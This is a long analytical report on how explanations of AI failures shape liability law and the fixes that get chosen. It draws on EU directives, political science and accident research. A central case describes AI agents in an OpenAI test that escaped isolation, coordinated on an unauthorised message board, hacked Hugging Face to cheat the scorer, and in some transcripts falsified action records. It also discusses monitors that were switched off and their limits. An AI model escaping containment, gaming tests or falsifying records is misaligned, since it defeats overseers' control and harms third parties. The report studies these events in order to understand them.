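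The national laws will also differ in substance. For example, each country decides whether to compensate pain and suffering. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" a claimant must face, which could make it easier for patients to benefit from the presumptions. The Directive does not expressly allow that variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

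Even in Germany, the new rules will reach patients slowly. If a company put the triage tool on the market in November 2026, the 1985 rules continue to apply unless someone later modifies it substantially. The law firm Wolf Theiss expects it to take some time before court decisions clarify how the new rules work in practice (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

### The law the EU dropped

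In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims that product liability does not cover. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output.

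This would have helped the triage patient most in a claim against the hospital. It could also have helped a woman who was wrongly refused a loan by a bank's scoring tool, if her country's law allowed damages for discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The argument resumed in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI. She compared AI to phone chargers, saying that people hold the manufacturer liable when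 one explodes in someone's house.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who led Parliament's work on the AI Act's 2026 amendments, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed by Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, listed Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's political group, among the MEPs who see gaps in the law.

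Kokalari has a point about timing, because much of the AI Act does not apply yet and no court has used the revised Product Liability Directive, so nobody can measure what the two laws fail to cover in practice. But the AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm and punish violations. It gives the refused loan applicant no right to damages, so she would have to rely on national law.

The revised Directive already treats AI that burns down a house much like a faulty charger, so Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds. Reviving the 2022 proposal, which the Commission withdrew, would not extend that treatment to other harms, because claimants would still have to prove fault. A law that made AI companies strictly liable for discrimination or financial loss would go further than that proposal.

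Her argument about testing is stronger. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have claimed under the Directive after OpenAI's models escaped from testing. An individual whose private files had been destroyed might also have failed to win compensation, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

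## How does a belief about the cause affect which fix is chosen?

A court decides who pays for a failure, but other people usually decide what to change. The hospital's managers will pick a fix long before a judge rules on the triage case, and health officials may write new rules without waiting for the ruling. These people will presumably try to fix whatever they think went wrong, and research on politics, news and accident investigation partly supports this. The research also suggests that people can do the reverse and name the cause that suits a fix they already want or can easily make.

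### Causal stories in politics

The political scientist Deborah Stone set out the best-known version of the theory in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022). She argued that a hardship becomes a political problem when people come to see it as the result of human action rather than fate. Political groups therefore compete over the explanation. The winning explanation identifies people who must stop what they are doing, pay or face punishment, and it gives others the authority to fix the problem.

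Stone sorted these stories into four types by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives hurricanes as an example of an accidental cause, and companies that put profit before pollution control as an example of an intentional one. Any of the four types could fit the triage case.

| Type of story | Action guided? | Result intended? | Triage version | Likely demand |
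|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | No | No | The symptoms were so unusual that nobody could have caught them | No change |
| Mechanical | No | Yes | The tool kept the queue short, as its designers intended | Redesign the tool |
| Inadvertent | Yes | No | The hospital chose 70 to avoid false alarms and didn't foresee missed heart attacks | Advice or a rule on thresholds |
| Intentional | Yes | Yes | The company knew the tool missed women and sold it anyway | Punish the company |

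Stone's evidence consists of examples from American politics. They show that advocates fight over causes as though the outcome mattered, but not how often winning the fight changes the policy. Because Stone says people choose causal stories strategically, her examples also fit the explanation that people choose a story to support a fix they already want. A group that has wanted stricter software rules for years will prefer the intentional story. John Kingdon, another political scientist, observed that advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. When that happens, the story and the fix will match even though the story did not lead anyone to choose the fix.

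### One patient or a pattern

Iyengar (1991), in *Is Anyone Responsible?*, looked for the effect in television audiences by comparing episodic news, which shows a particular case, with thematic news, which presents general evidence. Viewers who saw a report about one poor family were more likely to hold poor people responsible for poverty, while those who saw a thematic report were more likely to blame the economy or failed government programmes. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, argued that because television relies so heavily on episodic news, it hides the connection between national problems and what political leaders do about them.

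A report about one nurse and one woman with an aching jaw would be episodic. If a reporter instead found that the tool scored women too low at forty hospitals, readers would have more reason to look at the company.

Iyengar also separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989) surveyed people from Suffolk County, New York, before and after they watched videos about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. The distinction also applies to AI, since a reader can think the nurse caused the injury and still expect the software company to prevent the next one.

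Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, point out several weaknesses in Iyengar's experiments. He used real broadcasts, so the episodic and thematic versions differed in much more than whether they featured an individual, and the results varied by issue. The more serious problem for choosing fixes is that the evidence for the last step, from holding someone responsible to supporting a policy, is mostly correlational. Someone who distrusts the government may blame poor people for poverty and also oppose welfare, without either opinion causing the other. Ostfeld and Mutz called the experimental evidence linking episodic and thematic news directly to policy opinions "very small".

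Ostfeld and Mutz's own experiment shows that a story can change policy opinions without offering a different cause. A nationally representative sample of White Americans read about immigration policy, with or without specific, identified victims. Identifying the victims raised support for policies that would help them among readers who closely resembled them, but lowered it among dissimilar readers. Ostfeld and Mutz also describe experiments that changed only whether a person was named or part of an anonymous group. People were more generous to an identified victim and more punitive towards an identified wrongdoer. A newspaper that printed the nurse's name might therefore increase calls to discipline her even if it described the causes exactly as its rivals did.

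Other tests have had mixed results. The FrameWorks Institute's *The Case for Explanatory Stories* (2020) describes an experiment in which people read about Maria, whose teeth deteriorated because she had no dental insurance and couldn't afford treatment. Her story alone had no distinguishable effect on readers' sense of collective responsibility. A longer version made readers see a clearer role for public policy, but it explained the causes of Maria's situation and named possible solutions, so either addition could have persuaded them.

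Simmons (2019) tested reports of a police shooting that stressed either the officer's excellent record or the racial differences between the police department and the community. The effects of the two versions were inconclusive, but blame and preferred punishment differed by respondents' race and ideology. When people already hold strong views on a subject, one article's account of the cause may have little effect.

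### What investigators look for

Investigators' assumptions about what causes accidents can affect both the causes they find and the fixes they choose. In 2009, the safety researchers Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel studied accident investigation manuals. Every manual was based on the assumption that accidents result from chains of causes, and the manuals generally directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers summed up the consequences in two slogans, "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" and "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix". If a hospital's incident form has a box for staff errors but none for software settings, its investigators will probably find more staff errors and recommend more training.

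Manuals show how investigators are supposed to work, but practice can differ. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) reports interviews with 22 Swedish investigators. Many constraints besides the causes affected which remedies they recommended. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which a practical remedy was already available.

When investigators look only for causes they can fix, the available fixes determine which causes enter the report. The hospital's investigators can change the threshold and the nurses' training but not the model, so they might well stop there. This is a reasonable way to make a fix quickly, but it becomes a problem if someone reads their report as a complete account and concludes that the model was sound.

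An investigator's individual judgment also affects which fix is chosen. In *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators*, Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway studied how investigators using the same method can differ.

Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing how an account of an accident affects which fixes people choose. They gave 93 employees of construction companies one of three reports on the same real accident, in which a fitter knocked a heavy tool off a bolt and it fell 16 metres without hurting anyone. A third of the participants read the company's original report, which concentrated on the workers' mistakes. Another third read an analysis of strengths and weaknesses in how the site was organised. The rest read the workers' own accounts, including the constraints they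 had faced. Each participant then recommended three corrective actions.

| Recommendation | Original report | Analysis of the site | Workers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish the people involved | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Train or remind them | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| "The workers should have…" | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Protect against dropped tools | 25 | 26 | 15 |
| Change the physical workplace | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Change practices not directly involved | 32 | 28 | 50 |

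The table omits three smaller categories. Recommendations that focused on people made up 28% of the total after the original report, 8% after the analysis of the site and 5% after the workers' accounts. Only readers of the original report wanted anyone punished.

The account clearly mattered, but less than the headline percentages suggest. More than half of the people-focused recommendations from the original report were remarks such as "Workers should have used the tool lanyards", which is more a complaint than a fix. Even after reading a report that focused on workers' mistakes, participants aimed over 70% of their recommendations at the system.

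The workers' fuller accounts did not improve every recommendation. Their readers proposed fewer protections against dropped tools than readers of the cruder original report, and many more changes to practices that had not been directly involved. The original report may therefore have led to better recommendations for preventing another dropped tool.

The three reports also differed in their facts, because Heraghty added background information to the two he wrote. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of style from the effect of information. This matters less for studying misattribution, since real accounts of a failure also differ in what they leave out. More seriously, the main test treated about 300 recommendations as independent when they came from 93 people, which exaggerates the certainty of the result. Heraghty and colleagues call the findings "strongly suggestive" and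 open to other interpretations.

### The missing experiment on AI

A search found no experiment that gives people different explanations for the same AI failure and then measures which fixes they support. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) is close to this question because it asks how people would respond to AI failures. Its participants read about five types of failure by AI agents working for a user. They rated how serious each failure would be and how easily they would notice it, and said what they would do and whether they would delegate similar tasks again. However, the questions are about what a user would do about an agent, and the scenarios vary what went wrong but not the explanation for it.

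*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) is more relevant to how people explain AI failures. Its three studies examined how blame for AI systems, developers and users depends on whether the system explains its decisions, how harmful the decisions seem and how autonomous people think AI is. The third study tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed, but failed. Participants' written answers suggested that blame for the AI depended most on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. But these studies measured blame rather than which fix people would choose, and someone who refuses to blame a machine may still want it replaced.

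Goddard and colleagues also asked readers of road crash reports what should be done. Placing the crash in the context of other crashes shifted some of the readers' blame away from both people involved and increased their support for safer road design. As in the experiment about Maria, though, readers received extra information as well as a different emphasis.

In the dispute among AI researchers over PULSE, a belief about the cause also suggested a fix. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) interprets Yann LeCun's remark about white faces in the training data as implying that the data set should be repaired. In 2019, LeCun had shared a *New York Times* article arguing that bias in machine learning is easier to fix than bias in people. According to *Fuck the Algorithm*, many in the field share this view and dismiss the idea that the algorithm itself could be one of the causes. It is hard to tell whether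 researchers want better data because they blame the data, or blame it because it looks easier to repair than the alternatives.

*Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger, 2021) argues that the public's preferred policies depend on whether news reports attribute layoffs to foreign competition, costly government policies, market conditions or an event such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers could adapt this design to AI failures by giving all participants the same facts about the triage case, but varying whether an investigator attributes the injury to the nurse, the threshold, the training records or the model. Participants would then divide a fixed budget among training, a lower threshold, better records and independent testing. Some should also be told how well each fix works. If the named cause didn't affect this group's choices, the effect of a mistaken account would be fairly easy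 to correct with better information about fixes.

### Must a fix match the main cause?

The worry about misattribution usually assumes that the best fix addresses the main cause. A simple illustration with invented numbers shows when that is true. Suppose a triage tool is involved in 100 injuries, of which 60 come from hospitals' settings, 30 from poor training data and 10 from users' slips. There is money for only one fix. The number of injuries a fix prevents is

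injuries from that cause × share of them that the fix removes.

| Fix | Injuries from that cause | Prevented if every fix removes half | Prevented if the fixes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the settings | 60 | 30 | 24 (removes 40%) |
| Improve the data | 30 | 15 | 30 (removes all) |
| Train the users | 10 | 5 | 5 (removes half) |

If every fix prevents half of the injuries from the cause it targets, wrongly treating data as the main cause leads to 15 prevented injuries instead of 30. But if better data prevents all 30 injuries caused by data, and new settings prevent only 40% of the 60 caused by settings, the same mistake leads to the better choice, preventing 30 injuries instead of 24. The data fix prevents more injuries whenever the percentage it prevents is more than twice that of the settings fix.

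So a fix need not match the main cause, although the main cause is still a good first guess. Suppose nobody knows how well either fix works, and each is equally likely to prevent any share of the injuries it targets, from none to all. The settings fix would then prevent more injuries three times out of four, because it targets twice as many.

The table also assumes that each injury has one cause, which can hide how many injuries a fix could prevent. In the triage case, the injury required a low score, a high threshold and a nurse who didn't override. Suppose a lower threshold could also have prevented the 30 data injuries by setting off an alert despite the low score. The settings fix could then apply to 90 injuries. Even if it prevented only 40% of them, that would be 36 injuries, which puts it ahead of better data again.

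The worst mistake in this model is to blame something that contributed nothing. If the training records were fine, new records would prevent none of the 100 injuries, however much the company spent on them. Exaggerating a real cause is less dangerous, because fixing it will still prevent some injuries.

Anyone choosing a fix therefore needs to estimate how many injuries it would prevent, and a ranking of causes is only part of that estimate. Researchers can sometimes measure a fix's effect directly. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) describes a field experiment in which about 400 engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability. The researchers randomly varied the training data, the engineers' incentives, and what the engineers knew about bias. Most of the bias in the predictions came from biased data, so the popular explanation was largely right in this setting. Yet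 a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who received it worked harder and responded more to incentives. An analysis of the faulty predictions alone would have missed that part of the benefit.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it, even if that party played only a small part in causing it and did nothing wrong. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm they prevent.

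Prices can change the ranking in the illustration. Suppose each injury costs €20,000, new settings cost €50,000 and new data costs €300,000.

| Fix | Injuries prevented | Harm avoided | Cost of the fix | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the settings | 24 | €480,000 | €50,000 | €430,000 |
| Improve the data | 30 | €600,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |

Better data would prevent six more injuries than new settings but cost €250,000 more, or about €41,700 for each additional injury prevented. On these figures, new settings are the better value. Many people would object to weighing heart damage against money, and the data fix would be the better value if preventing an injury were valued at €50,000.

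The party that controls the faulty part is not always the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Hospitals choose the threshold, but each hospital sees too few missed heart attacks a year to tell which setting works best. The software company could compare results across all its customers and ship the tool with a safer default. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested asking who is in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Here, that is probably the company. The revised Product Liability Directive has a partly similar effect for defective products, because it lets the patient recover full compensation from the manufacturer.

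If the company always pays the whole bill, hospitals have less reason to choose their settings carefully. Calabresi's approach also requires good information about causes, because a court can't identify the cheapest avoider without knowing which precautions would have worked. A misleading account of the failure could distort that judgment too.

### Several independent safeguards

Often an organisation can afford more than one fix. New settings that prevent 40% of the injuries caused by the settings, combined with new data that prevents all of those caused by the data, would prevent 54 of the 100 injuries. A second safeguard also gives some protection if the organisation has misunderstood the cause.

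The falling tool shows why. The fitter had not attached a lanyard to it because the lanyards were still in his colleague's bag. The crew had put down no mats to stop a dropped tool, although their own risk assessment called for both mats and lanyards. Nobody on the crew had told the insulation workers on the scaffold below about the work overhead. The fitter needed that tool only because a larger wrench was unavailable for commercial reasons. One manager could blame careless workers and another the purchasing budget, yet both could agree to put down mats, which would help in either case.

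Several safeguards protect much better than one if they fail independently. If each of three such safeguards misses 10% of dangerous cases, all three will miss only one case in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail for the same reason, the second and third add no protection beyond the first, and one dangerous case in ten still gets through. The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which together block a danger only if their holes don't line up.

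In the triage case, a lower threshold and a louder alarm would not be independent, because both rely on the tool's score. Both would miss a woman whose heart attack scored 20. A rule that everyone over 50 with jaw pain gets a heart test does not use the score, so it would protect her whether the low score came from poor data, a flaw in the model or a clerk's typing error.

Safeguards have drawbacks. For example, a nurse who knows that a doctor will check her work may look less carefully. So it is still worth finding the cause even when an organisation can pay for several fixes, because knowing it helps managers decide which safeguards to keep and see whether two of them share a weakness.

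### Public blame as a warning

Public blame could help investigators even when it is misdirected. Killoran and Park propose treating complaints about AI as "telemetry", a stream of data about what has gone wrong. They accept that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but object that critics who dismiss blame for AI as scapegoating give institutions little guidance on how to respond to it. They divide the complaints into three kinds, each with its own remedy.

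| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What it may reveal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | Poor transparency | Explain the system and how the organisation uses it |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system has taken over a human decision | Restore human oversight |
| Condemnation | "The system put lives at risk" | The outcome broke a shared moral or safety norm | Technical fixes, and a review of the norms governing its use |

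The idea is appealing because complaints arrive early, take little effort to collect, and can come from people who see things the logs don't record. A UnitedHealth employee who complained of having to follow the algorithm would be describing diminished control, and the remedy in the table would be to give reviewers real authority. That remedy would fit the facts if managers did set the target that STAT reported.

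Other complaints are less informative. The triage patient's family would be expressing condemnation if they complained that no hospital should let a heart attack wait for four hours. They would be right, but their complaint would fit a bad model, poor records, a high threshold or a shortage of doctors equally well. Complaints of ignorance are also ambiguous, because people may not understand a system that is working properly. Killoran and Park base their categories on earlier research into blame, but their article is an opinion piece, and they do not test whether the kind of complaint predicts the kind of failure.

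Public blame, unlike engine telemetry, depends on what the institution has told the public, so using it as evidence can also be circular. An institution that blames its software and then treats the resulting complaints as evidence about the software will learn nothing new. The Stanford doctors who chanted "Algorithm sucks" may have been repeating their leaders' own explanation.

The more familiar risk is that blaming the AI shields people and institutions. Killoran and Park warn that companies can use "autonomous decision-making" as a defence. They propose tracing each complaint to the people who designed, bought and supervised the system. They suggest that the three kinds of blame correspond to existing forms of liability: product liability for developers, negligence for organisations that use the systems, and contributory negligence for users. The match is loose, since condemnation could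 involve any of these forms of liability. The leakage in the mock-juror study also suggests that blame for an AI doesn't always reach the company offering it.

However, people who blame an AI don't necessarily excuse its makers. In the mushroom study, blame for the app and blame for its developers tended to rise together. Whether the AI shields the people responsible for it may therefore depend on what happens after a complaint, especially on who interprets it. A hospital that sorts complaints about its own triage tool has a reason to classify them as ignorance and print a leaflet explaining the score. If it classified them as diminished control, it might have to give nurses more time and more authority to disagree with the tool.

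A regulator could reduce that conflict of interest by collecting complaints from many hospitals and classifying them before anyone knew the results of the investigations. It could then compare the complaints with the causes investigators found. If complaints of diminished control were common where nurses rarely overrode the tool, they would be worth acting on even when the people making them blamed "the algorithm".

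## Have mistaken accounts of AI failures led to the wrong policies?

To show that a mistaken account led to a bad policy, we need to know what people first said caused the failure, what independent investigators found, which fix each explanation implied, what companies or governments then did, and whether that worked. Few AI failures are documented this fully. The best example of a narrow diagnosis leading to a failed repair happened inside a company, OpenAI, rather than in government.

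### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but hundreds of them shared information on an unauthorised message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test on 20 July and announced this the next day.

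People offered three main explanations for the Hugging Face incident. Many early headlines suggested that the AI had rebelled. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, ABC7 reported that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own". Others blamed poor security. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored. Still others said that training had rewarded the agents for reaching a goal by any means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts much of the second and third explanations and adds that staff missed early warnings.

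| Explanation | Fix it implies | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI | Stop or slow the development of such models | Shut down the main model involved, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| Poor security | Isolate and monitor the agents better | Adding several independent layers of isolation, and extending monitoring to internal tests |
| Training that rewarded any route to a goal | Change what training rewards | Rewarding agents more widely for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely |
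| Missed warnings | Decide who must act and who can stop a test | Writing those rules, and telling staff to pause a run if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |

The "rogue" explanation is partly right. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, rejected the word in Stokel-Walker's article, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' instructions told them to use one specific flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. This outside review, by two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, also found that agents knew the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway. Their aim, however, seems to have been to cheat on the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety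 organisation Apollo Research, uses "rogue" for behaviour far outside what the developer intended, without any malicious goal behind it. His definition fits the evidence better than either the headlines or Woodward's reply.

The test helped cause the attack. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to find the board.

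OpenAI reports that attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

The evidence about safeguards comes closer to showing whether the attack would have happened if they had been in place. OpenAI built a new test of how readily its models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate fell as much as a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary customers get. The agents in July had neither. Because the same models behave very differently with these safeguards, their training alone doesn't explain the attack.

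The break-in probably required impossible tasks, agents that had learned to cheat rather than give up, a way out, and nobody watching. OpenAI's plan addresses most of these conditions, so the early talk of a rogue AI does not seem to have narrowed the company's response. It is not yet known whether the plan works.

### The repair that failed

OpenAI had already tried a narrower fix, and it failed within days. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to agents using the board in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report.

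On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team treated this as a break-in through flawed software. The team closed the weaknesses it had found, rebuilt the affected service and, as a side effect, wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had built a new board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

This looks like the subtler kind of misattribution. The flaws were real and worth fixing, but the fix left in place agents that had learned to look for other ways out. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy argues that patching one weakness is no longer enough if the system can get back to the same bad state by another route. He first read the case as a textbook example of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended, and later came to see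 it as also an organisational failure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside researchers also think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

Two things weaken the example. First, the responders on 27 June knew about the board and still let the run continue, so the trouble may have been poor judgment or poor communication rather than a false belief. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Second, nobody needed the right diagnosis to prevent the attack, because keeping the tests switched off would have worked whatever the cause.

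### Did the monitoring fail, or was it off?

Writing after an OpenAI presentation in early August, Küsters concluded that the company's monitoring had not detected the agents' behaviour. The method, chain-of-thought monitoring, uses software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Three weeks later, OpenAI said that these monitors had not been running on the tests. It wrote that its current system, had it been running, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

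If monitoring failed, OpenAI needs another method, but if it was off, OpenAI can switch it on. The evidence now better supports the view that it was off, but that doesn't resolve Küsters's other objection, about false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agents, 100 of which do something dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 99 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. Staff who found that only one alarm in a hundred was real might well stop reading them carefully.

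OpenAI's test was also easier than the real task. OpenAI had improved the monitors in its review using knowledge of what had gone wrong, and if the current system benefited from those improvements, the result overstates what a monitor would have caught in July. Monitoring may also become less useful. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) notes that OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable". A company could correctly identify a lack of monitoring as the problem and still choose a fix that becomes less effective with each new model.

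### What rests on OpenAI's word

OpenAI asked for the outside review but limited it to the weeks around the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that only OpenAI's own report covers everything from the events beforehand to the days afterwards.

| Finding | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack | Outside review, using data from OpenAI |
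| The agents wanted to cheat on the test | Outside review and OpenAI |
| Impossible tasks contributed | Outside review and OpenAI |
| Cheating increased during training | OpenAI only |
| Staff saw warning signs in May and June | OpenAI only |
| Customer safeguards cut attacks as much as a hundredfold | OpenAI only |
| Monitoring would have raised the alarm in time | OpenAI only |

The claim that training caused the behaviour depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned fixes would work. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used that model.

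The supported findings also have limits. The three reviewers had six days for about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The reviewers noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small tests in which agents had falsified the record of an action.

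The two reports differ slightly about the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because most could already produce the right answers and believed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI also reports this belief, but says its version of the scorer made no such check. The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would have done little to prevent the attack.

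OpenAI admitted to ignored warnings and missing safeguards, but it also described the incident as an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. A reader who accepts that description has less reason to want new rules. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Few were nearly as serious, but they make the underlying behaviour look less exceptional.

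METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents and to be able to run the models and examine training data. Among other things, it asks whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root causes.

### The response in Brussels

The European Commission already had a fix when the break-in became public. On 31 July, a Commission official said that the incidents showed the importance of "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers" (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The official was also referring to Anthropic's recent disclosure that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. The AI Act already required the makers of the most capable models to manage such risks, and the Commission's power to enforce this was due to begin on 2 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people.

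In October, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. Officially, it confirms only that it is assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that it is disputed whether the Act applies. Küsters argues that the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. On this reading, OpenAI had no clear duty to report an attack by a model it never meant to sell. But DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it powered about 5% of the agents involved, so the Commission's case could depend on a small minority of them. According to Stanciuc's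 report, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

The break-in probably happened partly because OpenAI had left its customer safeguards off for an internal test. If Küsters is right, the exemption makes the law least demanding during internal testing, when safeguards are weakest. Lawmakers wrote the exemption years before the break-in, so a mistaken account of this incident cannot explain it. Küsters suggests clarifying how companies should report such incidents, and notes that independent air accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones.

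A reporting duty helps only if somebody notices the incident. OpenAI has filed a report with the Commission about a separate incident in which its agents took over a German wiki. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, not OpenAI or the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### The response in the US Senate

American lawmakers proposed very different fixes after the same break-in. On 10 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into what he called "AI models going rogue", ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes growing concern in Congress at the time that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Hawley also blamed people, calling it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected problems. The Next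 Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that this charge relies on OpenAI's own account.

| Lawmaker | Main complaint | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | OpenAI's agents evaded its safeguards, and it limited the outside review | Mandatory independent audits |
| Chris Van Hollen, Democrat | Risks of OpenAI's models, citing the attack | Immediate access to information for federal cybersecurity agencies |
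| Bernie Sanders, independent | Companies are losing control of technology they don't understand | Ban "superintelligent" AI, and pause advanced AI until a regulator sets safety rules |
| Greg Casar, House Democrat | Poor isolation and flawed security practices | Release of the agents' logs. He is also sponsoring the House version of Sanders's bill |

Blumenthal's proposal follows fairly well from his complaint, but it predates the complaint. He and Hawley had introduced the bill he cites, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025, so it was a ready-made solution of the kind Kingdon described.

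Casar's position shows that a proposed fix can depend on more than the account of what went wrong. In a letter, Representative Casar's office blames "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", and the obvious remedy for those is better isolation. Justifying a pause on advanced AI requires a further argument, such as that companies can't be trusted to isolate their models or that no isolation will hold for long. Casar may well believe such an argument, and the failed repair in July gives it some support.

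Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals. ABC News points out that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, and that even narrow bills, such as one on children's online safety, have repeatedly stalled. For now, the most likely American error is to do nothing, for reasons that long predate this incident. The senators were also reacting to other news, including the resignation that week of an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly.

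### Uber in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is better documented because an independent agency investigated it. The first public account blamed the victim, Elaine Herzberg. Within days, Tempe's police chief suggested that the crash would have been hard to avoid because she had walked her bicycle out of the shadows. The police later blamed the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, after finding that she had been streaming a television show on her phone, and called the crash entirely avoidable.

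In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, agreed that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

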